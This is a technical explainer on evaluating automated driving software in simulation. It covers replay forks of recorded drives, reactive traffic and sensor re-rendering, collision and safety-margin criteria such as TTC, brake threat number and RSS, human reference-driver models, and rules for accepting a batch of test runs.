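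Schwall and colleagues applied the method to 6.1 million miles driven with safety drivers around Phoenix in 2019. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. Together with 65,000 driverless miles, the data contained 47 contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated, so the safety record would have left out most of them without the forks.

Waymo simulated each takeover with the software version that was in the car at the time. A newer version might have done better, but its developers had already learned from those events. For regression testing, Waymo instead adds takeovers to a library of scenarios and runs later versions on them.

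### Why replay breaks down

In log replay, other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does, and the software may also receive the recorded sensor data. This reproduces the drive accurately as long as the ego vehicle stays on its recorded path.

Suppose the recorded ego vehicle drove at a steady 30 m/s and another car followed 20 m behind at the same speed. In the fork, new software brakes at 6 m/s² until the ego vehicle reaches 20 m/s, which takes 1.7 s. The replayed car continues at 30 m/s and hits the ego vehicle 2.8 s after the braking began. A driver who braked the same way 1.5 s later would have stayed at least 5 m behind.

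The sensor data become inaccurate at the same time. When the ego vehicle reaches 20 m/s, it is 8.3 m behind its recorded position, but the images were taken from the recorded position, so a car ahead looks 8.3 m closer than it is. Braking appears to have had too little effect, so the software may brake harder, which increases the error.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured how much it matters whether the surrounding traffic reacts. They ran four driving systems in simulations built from real logs, 656 times with replayed traffic and 656 times with reactive traffic. In the reactive runs, each surrounding car follows its recorded path and speed until something blocks it, then brakes according to a standard car-following formula.

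| Runs that ended in a collision (of 656) | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle at fault | 113 | 139 |
| Ego vehicle not at fault | 195 | 9 |

Almost all the collisions that disappeared were rear-end collisions, in which a replayed car drove into an ego vehicle that had left its recorded path. Only 6% followed braking above 4 m/s², so gentle departures from the log are enough to cause these collisions. The increase in at-fault collisions could be due to chance.

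Larger departures from the recorded drive cause more problems. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,636 scenarios in which the ego vehicle turns, changes lane or changes speed differently from the log. With replayed traffic, the ego vehicle collided with another road user in 83% of them. They selected these scenarios because the new path creates a conflict, so the figure does not represent typical forks.

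### Limiting divergence or letting traffic react

The simplest remedy is to keep the run close to the log. The engineer can set a maximum distance between the ego vehicle's simulated and recorded positions. If the vehicle exceeds that distance, the engineer can end the run or mark the rest of it as unreliable. Waymo's takeover simulations cover only seconds for a similar reason. The drawback is that a run may end before the conflict does.

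Simulations can run longer when the traffic reacts to the vehicle being tested. Waymax, an open-source simulator that Waymo released in 2023, starts from recorded scenes and can either replay the other road users' movements or use models to control them. It represents road users as boxes on a map, without camera images, so it can test planning but not perception.

A car-following formula covers braking behind another vehicle, but not yielding, merging or hesitating at a junction. Learned traffic models, neural networks trained on many recorded drives, can in principle simulate all of these. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public benchmark, ranks these models by how closely the statistics of their simulated drives match those of real ones.

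Zhang, Peng and colleagues argue that this score is weak evidence of how well a traffic model will work in forks. In the challenge, the same model controls the ego vehicle and everyone around it, so it can coordinate their movements. In a real test, the software under test controls the ego vehicle and may do something the traffic model did not predict. Their benchmark therefore gives the model an ego path it cannot influence, and checks whether the other road users avoid the ego vehicle without leaving the road, hitting each other or moving in ways that real vehicles cannot.

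Some researchers prefer to test with replayed traffic despite its faults. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains its system with reactive traffic but tests it with replayed traffic, because a reactive test would mix the ego vehicle's errors with those of the traffic model. *DriveE2E* (2025) also replays recorded traffic and warns that reactive models may be unstable or unrealistic.

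In *AETHER*, the four systems ranked in the same order with both kinds of traffic, although adjacent systems were too close to tell apart. Replay may therefore be good enough for a rough comparison of two systems, but it is a poor basis for estimating a collision rate because most of the collisions it produced were artefacts. Li, Zhao and colleagues did not test whether their reactive traffic behaves like real drivers, so its lower collision count may not be accurate either.

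### Redrawing the sensor data

A toolset can reconstruct the recorded scene in three dimensions so that the software receives images that match the vehicle's new position. A common method, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a very large number of small, semi-transparent coloured blobs. An optimisation program adjusts them until pictures drawn from the recorded camera positions match the recorded images. The simulator can then draw the scene from other positions, and some systems produce lidar data from the same blobs.

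Image quality falls as the ego vehicle moves away from its recorded path, because the cameras did not record the back of a parked van or the far side of a hedge. Li, Zhao and colleagues measured the largest sideways offset at which a system's own object detection keeps at least 90% of the accuracy it has with redrawn images on the recorded path. It was 3 m for one system and 2 m for another. They also required the heading to stay within 10° of the recording. In their reactive runs, 64% of the at-fault collisions occurred within these limits, and they reported the others separately because poor images might have caused them.

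The limit is based only on comparisons between redrawn images, so it doesn't include the accuracy lost by redrawing them. On the recorded path, one system's detection score was 0.27 with redrawn images and 0.38 with real ones.

The method used to render other vehicles can also change the test result. *RECAST* (2026) tested one planner against cars that cut in, approached head-on or stood still, and the outcomes differed depending on how the cars were rendered. A crash in such a test may therefore result from a rendering error.

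These tools are now available outside research groups. NVIDIA's open-source simulator AlpaSim comes with about 900 reconstructed scenes of 20 s each, or five hours of driving, according to the company's *Which simulation tools for autonomous driving include hundreds of pre-built challenging scenarios* (2026). NVIDIA also reports that adding simulated drives to an evaluation reduced the variance of key real-world metrics by up to 83%. If variance is inversely proportional to the amount of data, an 83% reduction is equivalent to collecting about six times as much road data. Lower variance means that repeated estimates agree more closely, but they could still all be wrong in the same direction.

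Generative world models avoid the limits of reconstruction by generating what the cameras did not see. They are neural networks, trained on large amounts of video, that predict the next sensor images from the previous ones and the ego vehicle's actions. The Waymo World Model (Waymo, 2026) builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and produces both camera and lidar data. It can continue a recorded drive along a new route. Waymo says that reconstructed scenes break down visually when the new route differs too much from the original and that its model stays realistic, but gives no error figures. The model can also add things the fleet is unlikely to have recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant.

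### A re-simulation that did not match the drive

A fork may fail to reproduce the original drive even when its images and traffic are realistic. *Towards Cross-Verification and Use of Simulation in the Assessment of Automated Driving* (Wagner, Groh and colleagues, 2019) reports what amounts to a control test, run at the Technical University of Munich with BMW. A prototype drove itself at 100 km/h while another car cut in from the left and braked. The prototype's ordinary sensors recorded what the software received, and a satellite reference system, accurate to about 1 cm, recorded both cars' actual positions.

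They turned each of the two records into a scenario by fitting smooth curves of speed and heading to the measured positions, then ran the same driving software in both scenarios. On the road, the prototype had braked behind the other car, but in both simulations it reacted about 1 s earlier and changed lanes to the left.

The ordinary sensors had placed the other car about 1.4 m too far away, but the researchers calculated that this explains only 0.05 s. Most of the difference arose because the sensors largely derived speed from changes in position, so on the road the software detected the other car's braking late. Fitting smooth curves to the positions removed this delay, even in the scenario made from the sensors' own record. The smoothed data made the test easier, and the estimated accident risk was less than a tenth of that in the real drive. In the example cut-in, a one-second difference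 amounts to 10 m, which is more than the entire 9.2 m margin.

Wagner and colleagues then created 300 variants by changing the shape of the other car's path near the lane boundary and smoothing the result. The variants' estimated risks clustered around the risk of the re-simulated drive rather than that of the real one. They expected this because they had not yet built the sensor models they recommend, which would reproduce the delays and offsets typical of each kind of manoeuvre. Without those models, every variant has the error of the run it came from. The 2019 finding comes from a single test drive, but it shows why a developer should re-simulate the unchanged drive before creating variants. Wagner later produced 500 variants of one scenario in *Efficient Scenario-Based Assessment of Automated Driving Systems through Virtual Testing*, using patterns from recorded motorway manoeuvres.

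### Replacing the drivers in fatal crashes

Forks can also start from crashes that involved no automated vehicle. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, collected the fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm, which did not know the purpose of the work, reconstructed the vehicles' movements, mainly from police records. In 72 crashes, Waymo's software could take the place of at least one driver. The initiator was the road user whose unexpected action started the crash, and the responder was the one who had to react to it.

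The researchers could not simply put the software into the driver's seat at a recorded moment. If the original driver had been speeding, a vehicle that kept to the limit would arrive late and miss the other car altogether. They therefore aligned each test as follows:

1. Extend both vehicles' paths as if neither driver had tried to avoid the crash, and find where and when they would meet.
2. Time the Waymo vehicle so that, driving normally, it would reach that point at the same moment as the other vehicle.
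3. Start it far enough back that the other vehicle is out of sensor range and the software has time to settle.
4. Run the test with the other driver taking no evasive action.

Scanlon and colleagues report that the software avoided every crash in the initiator's role and 82% in the responder's role. They ran each case five times and counted the worst result, but no case's outcome changed between runs.

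| Role of the Waymo software | Simulated | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The perfect score as initiator is less impressive because many of these crashes began when someone ran a red light, failed to give way or drifted out of the lane, which software that follows the rules does not do. The test also cannot reveal crashes that only an automated vehicle would cause.

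The responder results are more informative. In 20 of the 32 avoided crashes, the software needed no hard braking or sharp steering, so a small error in the reconstruction would probably not have changed the result. Some other cases had very small margins. In the four crashes that became less severe, a vehicle turned left across the software's path, and the impact speed fell by 19% to 66%. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle struck the Waymo vehicle from behind.

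The reconstructions mostly left out surrounding traffic, which might have blocked the software's view, and the sensor models represented average performance. Both could make the results too favourable, while the assumption that the other driver never reacts generally makes them too harsh. Because of the alignment, the percentages measure how the software handles a conflict like the original one, not how many of the 72 crashes would have happened if Waymo vehicles had been on those roads.

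### What would have happened

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, give this distinction a precise form. Let H be the recording up to the fork, F⁺ the recording after it, a′ the new action of the ego vehicle, and Y the video that follows. World models usually calculate

p(Y | H, a′), the futures that are plausible after this history and action

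but a question about a particular drive requires

p(Y_a′ | H, F⁺), the video that the new action would have produced in this same episode

Suppose a car came out of a side street two seconds after the fork. A model that receives only the earlier video has no information about that car and may produce a convincing future without it. To work out what would have happened on this drive if the ego vehicle had acted differently, a simulator also needs the rest of the recording. It has to infer the state of the world from the whole log, replace the ego vehicle's action and then calculate what follows. Researchers in causal inference call these steps abduction, action and prediction.

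A real drive happens only once, so nobody can check a prediction of what would have happened if the car had acted differently. Zhang, Cui and colleagues therefore used the CARLA simulator, where they could run the same world twice with different ego actions and the same scripted traffic. Two world models given only the history and the new action failed to match what CARLA produced for that action. The match improved substantially when they projected the later recorded images into the new viewpoint and had the models fill in only the missing parts.

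A good fork therefore keeps the events that the ego vehicle could not have influenced, such as a car leaving the side street, and recalculates the ones it could have, such as the car behind braking. Log replay keeps both kinds of event as recorded. A world model that isn't given the recording from after the fork may not reproduce either kind.

A fork also proves less the longer it runs. At the start, the software receives the same inputs as on the road, so its first commands are strong evidence of what that version would have done, provided the toolset restored its state correctly. For about another second, other drivers have had little time to react to the change. After that, the outcome depends increasingly on models of human behavior, and this should be reported with the result. In the earlier example with a car 20 m behind, the gap shrinks by 10 m for every second that the driver behind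 takes to copy the braking. The fork can therefore show that a crash would have required a reaction time of more than 2 s, but not that this driver would have crashed. Data on drivers' reaction times can then be used to estimate the probability of a crash.

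## Success and failure criteria

So far, the only pass/fail criterion for the example cut-in has been that the ego vehicle does not touch the other car. This is easy to program but often gives the wrong result. A vehicle fails for a collision that nobody could have avoided, for instance after a cut-in with a gap of 8 m, but passes if it misses the other car by a few centimetres or never moves at all. Developers therefore judge a run by several criteria, which cover collisions and their severity, safety margins, traffic rules, comfort and progress.

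The table applies some of these criteria to the cut-in at three gaps. In each run, the ego vehicle starts braking 0.75 s after the lane change ends and decelerates at 6 m/s².

| Criterion | Gap of 25 m | Gap of 16 m | Gap of 12 m (the fork) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | Pass | Pass | Fail, at 6.8 m/s |
| Smallest gap above 2 m | 9.2 m, pass | 0.2 m, fail | 0 m, fail |
| TTC always above 1 s | 1.75 s, pass | 0.24 s, fail | 0 s, fail |
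| Brake threat number always below 0.8 | 0.48, pass | 0.98, fail | Above 1, fail |
| Deceleration at most 4 m/s² | 6 m/s², fail | 6 m/s², fail | 6 m/s², fail |

*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) used these limits for TTC and the brake threat number to judge four models of driver behaviour. The other limits are examples. At a gap of 16 m, the ego vehicle misses the other car by 17 cm, but a criterion based only on collisions gives this run the same result as the run at 25 m.

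### How bad a collision is

When a collision does happen, the speed at impact shows how much the vehicle achieved by braking. With a closing speed v, a gap g, a reaction time t and a deceleration b,

impact speed = √(v² − 2b(g − vt))

In the 12 m fork this gives an impact speed of 6.8 m/s, against 10 m/s without braking. A newer version of the software that reacted in 0.4 s would still hit the car, but at 2 m/s. A count of collisions would not show this improvement.

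Impact speed is only a rough guide to harm, because a collision at a speed that only dents a car may seriously injure a pedestrian. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo converts the details of a simulated impact into a probability of serious injury (level 3 or higher on a standard injury scale). A run counts as a serious injury event if this probability reaches 5% in a collision between vehicles, or 10% for a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. The threshold is 1.5% for child pedestrians, because the injury model did not account for age. Thresholds make events easy to count but hide differences in risk. With the 5% threshold, for example, a run with a 4.9% risk is not counted, while one with a 5.1% risk counts the same as one with a 50% risk.

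Waymo also counts collisions of any severity. Unlike the injury measure, this count leaves out collisions in which Waymo's vehicle was standing still or was hit only in the rear. Kusano and colleagues argue that the exclusions cannot affect the comparison with a simulated human driver, because that driver would have had the same collisions. That may not hold if the software brakes harder than the human would, since hard braking makes a rear-end collision more likely.

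### Safety margins

TTC is the most familiar margin, but it can miss a dangerous situation or flag a safe one. At the end of the 25 m cut-in, both cars drive at 20 m/s with 9.2 m between them. Because the gap is no longer shrinking, TTC is infinite. Yet if the other car braked to a stop at 6 m/s² and the ego vehicle did the same 0.75 s later, the ego vehicle would need a gap of 15 m to avoid a crash. In a traffic jam, a car that creeps towards another at 1 m/s from 0.9 m away has a TTC of 0.9 s and fails the 1 s limit, although it could stop within 10 cm.

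A TTC threshold can also miss side impacts. De Gelder and Op den Camp calculated TTC only while the other car was in front of the ego vehicle. When a car cut in so late that it hit the ego vehicle's side, the run had a collision but no low TTC, so a batch of runs could contain more collisions than TTC failures.

The brake threat number (BTN) measures how much of the available braking a vehicle needs. In its simplest form, for a car ahead at constant speed,

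BTN = (v² / 2g) / b_max

where v²/2g is the deceleration that would just avoid a collision and b_max is the most the brakes can deliver. Above 1, braking can no longer prevent the crash. De Gelder and Op den Camp use a version that also limits how quickly braking force can build up.

With b_max = 6 m/s², the BTN in the 12 m fork is 0.69 when the lane change ends and passes 1 about 0.37 s later, almost a second before the impact. It therefore shows when the ego vehicle could no longer avoid the crash by braking. However, BTN does not account for steering, and it depends on the assumed grip. On a wet road that allowed only 3 m/s², the BTN in the 25 m cut-in would be 0.95 instead of 0.48 when the ego vehicle starts to brake.

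Both measures assume that the other car keeps its speed. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye, assumes that it may brake hard at any moment. As Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, set it out, the minimum safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

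The car behind travels at speed v_r and the car in front at v_f. The car behind may accelerate at rate a during its reaction time ρ and then brakes at b_min or harder, while the car in front brakes at no more than b_max. The first two terms are the distance the car behind covers during its reaction time, the third is its stopping distance after that, and the last is the stopping distance of the car in front.

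With ρ = 0.75 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 6 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the safe gap is 81 m when the other car cuts in and 29 m once both cars drive at 20 m/s. The ego vehicle therefore violates the RSS distance throughout a cut-in that it handled well. A tester who failed every such run would be misusing RSS, whose purpose is to ensure that the automated vehicle does not cause an accident. Because the other car removed the safe gap, the pass criterion should be whether the ego vehicle braked as required and then dropped back to 29 m. The result also depends heavily on the assumed values. With b_min = 4 m/s², the first safe gap grows from 81 m to 122 m.

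### Traffic rules, comfort and progress

Some traffic rules already contain numerical limits. UN Regulation 157 sets international approval rules for automated lane keeping on motorways, and its original 2021 version applied at up to 60 km/h. The text on Lexploria, a legal research site, defines the minimum following distance as the vehicle's speed multiplied by a time gap, which rises from 1.0 s at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 s at 60 km/h. At 50 km/h, the time gap is 1.5 s and the distance is 20.8 m. As with RSS, another car can cut in and leave the ego vehicle closer than the minimum, so a fair criterion gives the ego vehicle some time to restore the distance.

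Mattas and colleagues distinguish between requirements on what a vehicle must achieve and requirements on how it must drive. They warn that arbitrary rules about how to drive restrict engineers' designs and can make driving less safe. For example, if a criterion required the ego vehicle to brake for a cut-in, a vehicle that instead moved safely into an empty lane would fail.

Comfort criteria limit deceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. They matter for safety too, because a vehicle that brakes hard for no reason endangers the traffic behind it. In the 25 m cut-in, the ego vehicle braked at 6 m/s², but 4 m/s² would have left a gap of 25 − 7.5 − 12.5 = 5 m, so the hard braking was unnecessary. A comfort limit detects this, but a collision check does not. In the 12 m fork, the same limit would penalise the ego vehicle for braking hard even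 though that was the right response.

Progress criteria identify vehicles that are safe only because they barely move. A test might require the ego vehicle to reach the end of the road within a minute, or never to fall more than 5 m/s below the speed of the car ahead. A fixed time limit can fail a vehicle that correctly waited for a pedestrian, so it makes sense to measure progress against what the traffic allowed.

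### Turning a rule into a number

Signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time, gives a run a score as well as a verdict of pass or fail. The score shows how close the run came to the limit, which the verdict alone does not show. It is positive if the run satisfied the rule and negative if the run broke it.

The simplest rules compare a quantity with a limit. "The gap exceeds 2 m" scores the gap minus 2 m at each moment. Longer rules combine such scores:

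- "Always A" takes the lowest score of A over the period.
- "Eventually A" takes the highest.
- "A and B" takes the lower of the two scores.
- "A or B" takes the higher.

The score for "the gap always exceeds 2 m" is therefore the smallest gap minus 2 m. The 25 m cut-in scores 9.2 − 2 = +7.2 m, the 16 m cut-in scores −1.8 m, and the 12 m fork scores −2 m.

Rules with time limits can be scored the same way. Suppose the ego vehicle must restore a time gap of 1.6 s within 10 s of the cut-in. The score at each moment is the gap minus 1.6 s times the ego vehicle's speed, and "eventually" takes the highest value in those 10 s. If the ego vehicle settles 9.2 m behind the other car at 20 m/s, it scores 9.2 − 32 = about −23 m, so the run fails this rule even though it comfortably passed the first.

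In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) scored simulated tests against a rule written in a closely related language, metric temporal logic. The test vehicle turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on. The larger a positive score, the more the recorded run would have had to change to break the rule. They sorted the tests into safe and unsafe and picked examples to repeat on a test track. Such scores can also guide a search for failures.

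The scores also have weaknesses. Every collision scores −2 m on the gap rule, whether the cars touched at 2 m/s or at 10 m/s, so engineers need to measure impact speed separately. "Always" keeps only the worst moment, so a brief dip below the limit scores the same as ten seconds at the same depth. "And" takes the lower of two scores, which may be in different units. If the second rule is "deceleration stays below 7 m/s²", the 25 m cut-in scores +7.2 m on the gap rule and +1 m/s² on the deceleration rule, and the combined score is 1 only because 1 is the smaller number. Dividing each score by a typical value for its quantity makes them comparable, but someone has to choose those values.

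### Comparison with a reference driver

None of these criteria can show whether a particular collision was avoidable. A common solution is to run the scenario twice, once with the ADS and once with a simulated human driver, called a reference driver. The ADS fails if it crashes and the reference driver does not. If both crash, the collision counts as unpreventable.

UN Regulation 157 uses the idea of a "competent and careful human driver" and includes several methods for calculating which collisions such a driver, or a capable automated vehicle, could prevent. The table compares these methods with NIEON, a model Waymo developed.

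| Reference | When it brakes for a cut-in | Maximum deceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-in rule in UN Regulation 157 | 0.35 s after the other car is 0.3 m into the lane, if TTC is low | 6 m/s² |
| Competent and careful driver | 1.15 s after the other car strays more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, once TTC is below 2 s | 7.6 m/s², reached in 0.6 s |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | As soon as the predicted paths suggest a conflict | 4 m/s² as a precaution, 6 m/s² in an emergency |
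| NIEON | After a response time that depends on how quickly the conflict develops | 8.3 m/s², reached in 0.3 s, with or without swerving |

To apply the second row to the 12 m fork, suppose the other car moves 3.5 m sideways in a smooth 2 s lane change. It strays more than 0.375 m from its lane centre after 0.42 s, so the competent and careful driver brakes at 1.57 s, before the lane change has ended. The gap is then 16.3 m. With this driver's gradual build-up of braking, matching the other car's speed takes 9.5 m, so the driver avoids the crash with almost 7 m to spare. The example ADS, which waited until 0.75 s after the lane change, therefore fails.

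If the other car instead changes lanes in 1 s, again ending 12 m ahead, the reference driver still takes 1.15 s to respond. It starts to brake 0.36 s after the lane change ends, with only 8.4 m left, and crashes, so an ADS that also crashed would be excused. A driver who responded to the more abrupt manoeuvre 0.2 s sooner would have avoided the collision.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, found the same weakness in real traffic. They took 38 near-crashes from a study that recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers driving. In each one, a slower car cut in and the driver braked to avoid it. The researchers reconstructed both cars' movements and replaced the driver's braking with the responses of the two driver models from the regulation.

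| | Competent and careful driver | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (median) start of braking, compared with the human | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked later than the human | 27 of 34 events | 10 of 38 events or fewer |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The competent and careful driver did not brake in four further events, none of which ended in a crash. All three of its crashes happened when the other car moved sideways quickly. The Fuzzy Safety Model, by contrast, sometimes braked too early. In five events it braked more than 2 s before the human did, and once it braked for a car still two lanes away.

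The same regulation can therefore lead to opposite verdicts, depending on the reference model. If an ADS crashed in one of those three events, it would pass under one model and fail under the other, although a real driver had avoided the crash. An overcautious reference model can make the test too strict. If it brakes when a neighbouring car merely drifts within its lane, it may already be clear when that car later swerves across. The regulation would then classify the crash as preventable even though no careful human could have prevented it.

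The human drivers in this comparison were also an imperfect standard. Two thirds were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues believe the sample was closer to average or slightly worse drivers than to careful ones. This strengthens the case against the first model, since a careful driver should have done at least as well as they did, but weakens the case against the second, since a careful driver might well have braked earlier. Mattas and colleagues, who proposed the Fuzzy Safety Model, see early, gentle braking as its main advantage and criticise the regulation's other models for ignoring defensive driving.

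### Waymo's reference drivers

NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict", represents a sober driver who is always looking at the danger, which no real person manages all the time. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues explain in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that a fixed reaction time is unrealistic because people respond faster when a situation develops quickly. NIEON's response time therefore depends on the time between the first surprising sign, such as a car starting to turn, and the moment the danger is clear. Waymo fitted this relationship to recordings of human crashes and near-crashes.

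The researchers applied NIEON to the 16 reconstructed Chandler crashes in which Waymo's software, in the responder's role, had to brake or swerve hard.

| Result in 16 conflicts | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoided | 12 | 10 |
| Less severe than the original crash | 4 | 5 |
| Not less severe | 0 | 1 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

A lead of two collisions in 16 is weak evidence by itself. The individual cases add some support, because the injury risk was lower with Waymo's software in all six crashes that NIEON could not avoid. In each of them, a vehicle turned left across the path, and in three NIEON had not begun to react before impact. Waymo's software did better mainly because it responded earlier.

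NIEON takes over only once a conflict exists, and until then the simulated car drives exactly as Waymo's software drove it. The comparison therefore tests only the emergency response, not whether a good human driver would have slowed down earlier. This setup can also produce odd results. In the one case where NIEON did not reduce the severity, it started at Waymo's speed, which was at the speed limit, while the original driver had been going slightly slower.

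In June, Waymo (2026) announced a successor called ReD, short for Reference Driver, which it had developed with Delft University of Technology. NIEON mainly models when a person responds, while ReD also models what the person does and how they adjust as the situation changes. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describe the underlying research model, which repeats five steps:

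1. It registers how large the other vehicle appears and how fast that size is growing. Growth below a threshold goes unnoticed, so it recognises small speed differences late at long distances.
2. It predicts many possible paths for the other vehicle. At first it favours paths that obey traffic norms, but it stops doing so once the vehicle breaks one, for example by leaving its lane.
3. It calculates how badly the current plan serves the driver's aims, such as keeping speed, staying in lane and avoiding a crash. The researchers call this mismatch surprise, and it accumulates over time.
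4. If the total reaches a threshold, the model searches for a new plan, which can combine braking and swerving. Otherwise it continues with the old one.
5. It carries out the first action of the plan within human limits, including 0.2 s to move a foot between the pedals.

The simulated driver reacts sooner in more dangerous situations because they produce surprise faster. The competent and careful driver lacks this sensitivity to urgency. Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to human data from two types of conflict, a car ahead that brakes and an oncoming car that enters the lane. They then tested it without further changes on a third type, a car that fails to give way at a junction. The model closely reproduced the drivers' behaviour in that conflict too. None of the three conflicts involves a car cutting in from the next lane.

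NIEON can calculate a response time only after people mark the start and end of the surprising event, whereas Waymo says ReD is fully automated and could evaluate thousands of scenarios. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can examine the model. The announcement contains no results for Waymo's own software measured against ReD.

Even with better models, someone still has to decide how good the reference driver should be. Kusano and colleagues state that Waymo adjusts how strict its NIEON reference driver is by changing the response time, and that it uses a faster NIEON for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles. There are good reasons for this, but the same software could pass against a slower driver and fail against a faster one, so a developer that chooses its own reference also sets the difficulty of its test. A result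 is much more informative if it includes the reference driver's response time and shows how the verdict changes when that time is a few tenths of a second shorter.

### When criteria conflict

Criteria often conflict. For example, if a van blocks a lane and the ego vehicle can pass it only by crossing a solid line, the vehicle must either break a traffic rule or wait without making progress. Adding up weighted scores is a poor solution, because high scores for comfort and speed could compensate for a collision.

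A rulebook avoids this by ranking the rules. To compare two runs, a program first looks at the highest rule. If one run breaks it less severely, that run is better, whatever happened further down. Only if they are equal does the program move on to the next rule. A simple rulebook for the cut-in might be:

1. Do not injure anyone.
2. Do not collide with anything.
3. Keep a gap of at least 2 m.
4. Obey traffic rules.
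5. Brake at no more than 4 m/s².
6. Make progress.

With a gap of 25 m, braking at 6 m/s² and at 4 m/s² both satisfy the first three rules. If they are also equal on the fourth, the gentler braking is better because it is more comfortable. With a gap of 12 m, the second rule takes priority and hard braking is correct.

Under this rulebook's strict ranking, the ego vehicle in the van example would wait forever. The developer could add an exception for blocked lanes, or give the two rules equal rank and let a person decide. Strict ranking can also give small differences too much weight. If the third rule required the largest possible gap instead of at least 2 m, one extra centimetre would justify an emergency stop. Higher rules therefore work best with a limit beyond which further improvement no longer counts.

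Kusano and colleagues report that when Waymo compared a new release with the previous one, the new version had more simulated collisions in a group of scenarios where a pedestrian crossed in front of the vehicle. The old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder but was sometimes still in the pedestrian's path. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and accepted it, partly because the collision count was only one worse relative to NIEON, its reference driver. But NIEON had also inherited the new approach, so its own results had changed. A reference driver that depends on the software under test can hide part of a real deterioration, so engineers should also compare the two versions directly.

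### Failed runs and invalid runs

A criterion is meaningful only if the intended situation occurred, so a program should check that each run is valid before it judges the ego vehicle. For the 25 m cut-in, it could check that the other car completed its lane change, that this car was travelling at 20 ± 0.5 m/s, and that the simulator reported no errors. A run that fails any of these checks is invalid and counts as neither a pass nor a failure. The engineer repairs the test and repeats it.

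Counting invalid runs as passes lowers the measured failure rate. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 runs end in a failure and that the cut-in never happens in another 200. The failure rate is 4% if the program counts those 200 as passes and 5% if it excludes them.

Runs are hard to classify when the ego vehicle prevents the intended situation. If it detects the other car drifting and slows down early, the final gap may be 35 m instead of 25 m. Discarding this run would remove an example of good driving, but counting it as a pass would suggest that the vehicle can handle a 25 m gap, which the run did not test. It is better to base validity only on what the ego vehicle could not influence, and to report runs like this one separately as "conflict avoided".

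Engineers also need to set the validity rules before they see the results. People tend to examine failures more closely than passes, and if they look hard enough, they can usually find a flaw in the simulation that seems to justify discarding a failure. Applying the same automatic checks to every run prevents this.

A valid run may still pass a vehicle too easily, which Li and colleagues call false acceptance. In their example, the vehicle approaches a green light that it can pass without changing its speed, so a careful system and a reckless one behave alike. A simple check is to run the scenario with a driver who does nothing. In the example cut-in, this driver hits the other car after 2.5 s, so a vehicle must respond to pass. In 14 of the 38 near-crashes that Olleja and colleagues studied, the cars would not have touched even if the driver had done nothing, so these events could not be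 used to compare how well drivers avoid crashes.

### Rules for accepting a batch

A release decision depends on thousands of runs, so the developer also needs a rule for the whole batch. Requiring zero failures works for a small set of situations that any competent driver can handle, but not for a large set that includes unavoidable collisions. A maximum failure rate allows for such collisions, but success in easy scenarios can then hide a serious weakness, such as poor handling of cyclists at night.

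Kusano and colleagues describe a compromise in which Waymo groups its scenarios by type of conflict and type of road user. In every group, its software must have no more collisions and no more serious injury events than NIEON. The same must hold for all vehicle scenarios combined and for all pedestrian and cyclist scenarios combined. Before Waymo started driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, it ran more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, and the software met the criterion for both measures.

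Such a comparison works only if the scenarios distinguish good drivers from bad ones. Waymo therefore runs each group with several versions of NIEON that have different response times. If a statistical test finds no significant difference between their failure rates, the group contains too many trivial or hopeless scenarios, and engineers add more scenarios to it. The test does not involve Waymo's own software, so engineers cannot use it to pick scenarios that favour the software.

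Researchers disagree about whether comparing totals is enough. Olleja and colleagues argue that an ADS should never crash where a competent and careful driver would not. Kusano and colleagues consider it impractical to beat the reference in every scenario, partly because NIEON has an unfair advantage. Waymo simulates it three times, braking straight ahead, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result, while a real driver has to choose without knowing the outcome.

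Both the total number of crashes and the results in individual scenarios matter. Suppose that NIEON crashes in five of 100 cut-ins and the ADS crashes in four others. The ADS passes on the total, but an attentive human could have avoided all four of its crashes. The total is a reasonable basis for the release decision, provided that engineers investigate each of the four and explain why the software did worse. If all four have the same cause, such as late recognition of motorcycles, the developer should have tested that group of scenarios separately.

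## Parameterization: turning one scenario into a family of tests

A batch of 100 cut-in tests usually comes from a single logical scenario, with different values for each run. Engineers choose which quantities vary, over what ranges and in which combinations. Any quantity they leave out keeps the same value in every test, however many they run.

### The formal definition

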